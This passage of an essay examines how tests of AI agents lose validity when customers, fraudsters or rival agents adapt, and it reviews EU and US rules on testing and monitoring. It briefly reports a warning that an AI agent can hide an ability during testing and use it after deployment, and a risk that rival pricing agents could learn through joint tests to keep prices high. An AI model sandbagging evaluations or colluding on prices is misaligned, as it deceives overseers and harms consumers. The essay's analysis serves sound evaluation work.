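They needed no records of past opponents to establish this, and the result will hold as long as the rules of the game stay the same. The computation took about 900 years of processor time, spread over many machines. The program also wins less from a weak opponent than a player who had studied that opponent could. The guarantee applies only to two-player games. With three players, two can play in ways that hurt the third, so an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees the third player anything.

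In poker, an opponent does best for himself by doing the most damage to the program, so the worst case is a reasonable forecast of how a very good opponent will play. The retailer's worst case is that all million customers file false claims. With 30% of claims checked, that would cost $28 per customer, about 35 times the expected loss. This would happen only if even people with a personal threshold of $900 cheated for an expected gain of $28. To keep the loss within $1 per customer in that case, the retailer would have to check 97.5% of claims.

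The bound is so weak because it assumes nothing about what customers want. Assuming that they file only when they gain from it lowers the bound to a useful figure, but the retailer then has to know what filing costs them. The guarantee therefore depends on evidence about customers again and can lapse.

### What a small pilot measures

Suppose the retailer had tested its original plan, to pay every claim, on a random 5% of cases, with clerks handling the rest as before. Customers can't tell in advance who will handle a claim, so they respond to the average approval rate:

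0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525

At that rate, 2.1% of customers file false claims. The AI agent pays every false claim it receives, so the loss in its cases is 0.021 × $40, or $0.84 per customer, which is within the $1 limit. When the agent takes over every case, customers face an approval rate of 100%, 4% of them file false claims, and the loss is $1.60 per customer, which is above the limit.

The pilot uses real customers, assigns cases at random and can be large enough to make chance unimportant. It even gives customers time to learn the average approval rate. Its result is an accurate measurement of an AI agent that handles 5% of cases. If the AI agent handles a share f of them, the loss in its cases is

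$0.80 + $0.80 × f

A pilot would have to cover a quarter of all cases before the loss reached $1.

This formula also suggests a remedy, which is to run two pilots of different sizes. Pilots on 5% and 20% of cases would give losses of $0.84 and $0.96, and a straight line through these reaches $1.60 at full scale. With a million customers, chance could put the estimate between about $1.28 and $1.92, but even the lowest figure is enough to reject the plan. The straight line is exact here only because of how customers' thresholds are distributed in the example, and the estimate would not account for the gang with the stolen accounts. Still, if the loss grows with the size of the pilot, the retailer knows that customers are reacting.

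A more direct method is to test whole markets, with the AI agent handling every claim in some cities and clerks handling every claim in others. Customers in the agent's cities then face the approval rate they would face after a full launch. Similarly, in a 2013 study of a French job placement program for young graduates, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of job seekers who got help across 235 local labor markets. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who didn't. A comparison within one market would have counted those losses as a benefit of the program.

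Using whole markets leaves far fewer units to compare, since ten cities give only ten observations no matter how many customers live in them. A city may also be too small to attract serious fraud. The Kenyan fraudster with the 30 SIM cards probably wouldn't have spent months on a test city where he could take at most $2,000.

For AI agents that deal with one another, the market has to include the other side's software, as the German gasoline stations showed. Reid and colleagues propose that organizations test their agents together in a shared environment, and Trivedi and colleagues want test environments in which counterparties adapt. Joint tests are a good idea for a buyer and its suppliers, but competing sellers would have to be more careful, because their pricing agents could use the test to learn how to keep prices high. A company that can't arrange a joint test can build its own imitations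 of the counterparties. Reid and colleagues consider this less realistic, because it depends heavily on the company's assumptions about how others design their agents.

Longer trials help when counterparties have to learn, as the German pricing software did. Announcing the rule shortens the time they need, but the retailer also has to consider how long customers expect the rule to last. If it announces generous refunds for one month only, some customers will hurry to claim them, like firms that buy machines before a tax credit ends, and the pilot will overestimate the loss.

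Some counterparties may even deliberately behave well during a trial. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI agent can hold back an ability during testing and use it after deployment. A patient gang that knows about the retailer's trial has a similar reason to file nothing until the retailer adopts the lenient rule.

### Watching for a reaction

The certificate ends if more than 3.5% of customers file false claims, and the retailer can use the AI agent's random checks to estimate how close it is to that limit. At 2.9%, a million customers file 29,000 false claims a year, and checks on 30% of them expose about 167 a week. At 3.5%, they would expose about 202. If the retailer sets an alarm at 194 a week, chance alone will set it off about once a year while the rate stays at 2.9%. If the rate rises to 3.5%, the alarm will go off in about seven weeks out of ten.

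A retailer with 10,000 customers would catch only 87 false claims a year at the lower rate and 105 at the higher one. An equally strict alarm, applied to the full year's count, would miss the rise about half the time. A small company therefore can't rely on the same kind of monitoring and needs a wider margin or a cap.

The alarm doesn't show why false claims have increased. To find out, the retailer could keep a few thousand customers on an announced checking rate of 50% and compare them with everyone else. Software that makes claims easier to file would raise the share of false claims by about the same amount in both groups. A gang that paid $25 per account would file only outside the 50% group, where the expected gain is $28, because inside it the gain is $20 and the gang would lose money. The retailer could respond to the gang by checking 40% of claims, which lowers the expected gain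 to $24. If the software were the cause, the retailer would have to estimate the whole reaction again.

This comparison is a stability test similar to those economists ran on relations from before and after 1979. Those tests often missed real changes, so the certificate should state how large a shift the test can detect and how long detection takes. The retailer can check the alarm by having staff secretly file false claims and counting how many its checks expose.

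Reid and colleagues discuss how tests go out of date when AI agents work across organizations. In their example, an AI agent that books reservations passes a test against a handful of others. Six months later, dozens compete for the same places and have changed their strategies, partly in response to one another. Reid and colleagues recommend updating the test environment regularly and measuring whether the AI agent has drifted from its own past behavior. The second measurement is easy to make, but it can give false comfort, because the retailer's AI agent could follow the same rule for years while the people filing claims learned to beat it.

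### Publishing the rule

Announcing the 30% makes the reaction easier to predict, just as showing people the formula did in Kenya. It also makes the certificate last longer. If the retailer had tested a secret rule, its evidence would describe customers who didn't know the rule, and would lose its value when someone posted the rule online.

The immediate drawback is more gaming. If customers now believe the retailer checks half of all claims, telling them it checks 30% will raise the share who file false claims from 2.0% to about 2.8%. The retailer would have faced this increase eventually, but perhaps not for years.

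The harm from publishing a checking rule depends on the rule. Suppose the AI agent checked every claim above $35 and no others. Customers who knew this would ask for $35 and always get it, which is better than an expected $28 and enough to make stolen accounts profitable. When the AI agent checks claims at random, knowing the rate doesn't help anyone choose a claim that will go unchecked. The poker program's guarantee relies on the same principle, since an opponent may know how often it bluffs but not whether it is bluffing now. The retailer can publish its checking rate as long as it keeps each draw secret.

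### Legal requirements in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess borrowers. An AI agent that handles refunds would probably fall outside this group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

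*Article 9* of the EU AI Act (European Commission online text) requires providers to test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they choose themselves in advance. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, find the same pattern in American standards and guidance, where regulators insist on evaluation without specifying how to do it. A provider could therefore test a hiring system only on applications that people wrote for human recruiters.

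The act does give some grounds for objecting to such a test. Providers have to consider foreseeable misuse, which can result from human behavior or from interaction with other AI systems, according to the definition in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it is doubtful that an applicant who claims to be more analytical is misusing the system, or even using it. *Article 15* requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to withstand errors that arise when they interact with people. But its provision on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after deployment, and a hiring system with a fixed rule can have the same problem when applicants learn.

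Providers can also test in real-world conditions. The act as adopted in 2024 limited such tests of high-risk systems to six months, extendable once by another six. That is a short time if counterparties learn as slowly as the German pricing software did.

The largest gap is in the rules for when an approval ends. Under *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's text defines this as a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A company therefore has to repeat the assessment if it makes such a change, but not if every applicant learns how to game the system.

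CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research center, describes a hospital where updating one AI system could make another dangerous. The first system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. The second uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterward. The first system's provider updates it with data from more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and its estimates improve. But the scores no longer mean what they did when the alarm system was tested, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Probably neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

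Article 43 also has an exception that resembles certifying a range of rules. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider described and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications. CERRE points out that this lets providers choose between a broad first assessment and repeated later ones. The retailer faced the same choice when it decided how many checking rates to try.

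The EU AI Act addresses counterparties' reactions mainly through monitoring. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and, where relevant, to analyze how it interacts with other AI systems. Article 9 requires them to evaluate any new risks they find in the data. A provider that monitors well should therefore notice a reaction, though perhaps only after it has done harm. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027, and could use it to ask providers which reactions they assumed and which events would invalidate their tests.

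The EU has older rules for trading algorithms, whose counterparties react faster than job applicants do. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires investment firms to run their main tests in an environment separate from live trading. Firms must settle their testing methods before they deploy or substantially update an algorithm, and the UK has kept this rule in the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*. They must also repeat stress tests every year, including one with twice the highest message volume of the past six months.

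Separate test environments protect the market from a faulty algorithm, but they also keep real rivals out of the test. Doubling the number of messages shows whether the system can cope with a busy day, not whether someone has found a way to trade against it. RTS 6 partly makes up for this by requiring a firm, before deployment, to cap the value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of instruments and venues it trades on. These limits don't depend on anyone's behavior. Combining them with testing is sensible because a firm can measure its positions exactly even when it can't know how its rivals will respond.

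American bank supervisors came closest to making a change in counterparties a reason for review. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. They told banks to monitor whether changes in products, clients or market conditions meant that a model needed adjusting or replacing, and to review each model at least once a year. A lender whose borrowers had learned to improve their scores would have had reason under this guidance to reconsider its approval of the model, even if the model had not changed. But the supervisors wrote the guidance for models that produce estimates, such as the probability of a default, and left each bank to decide how much its clients had to change before a model needed replacing.
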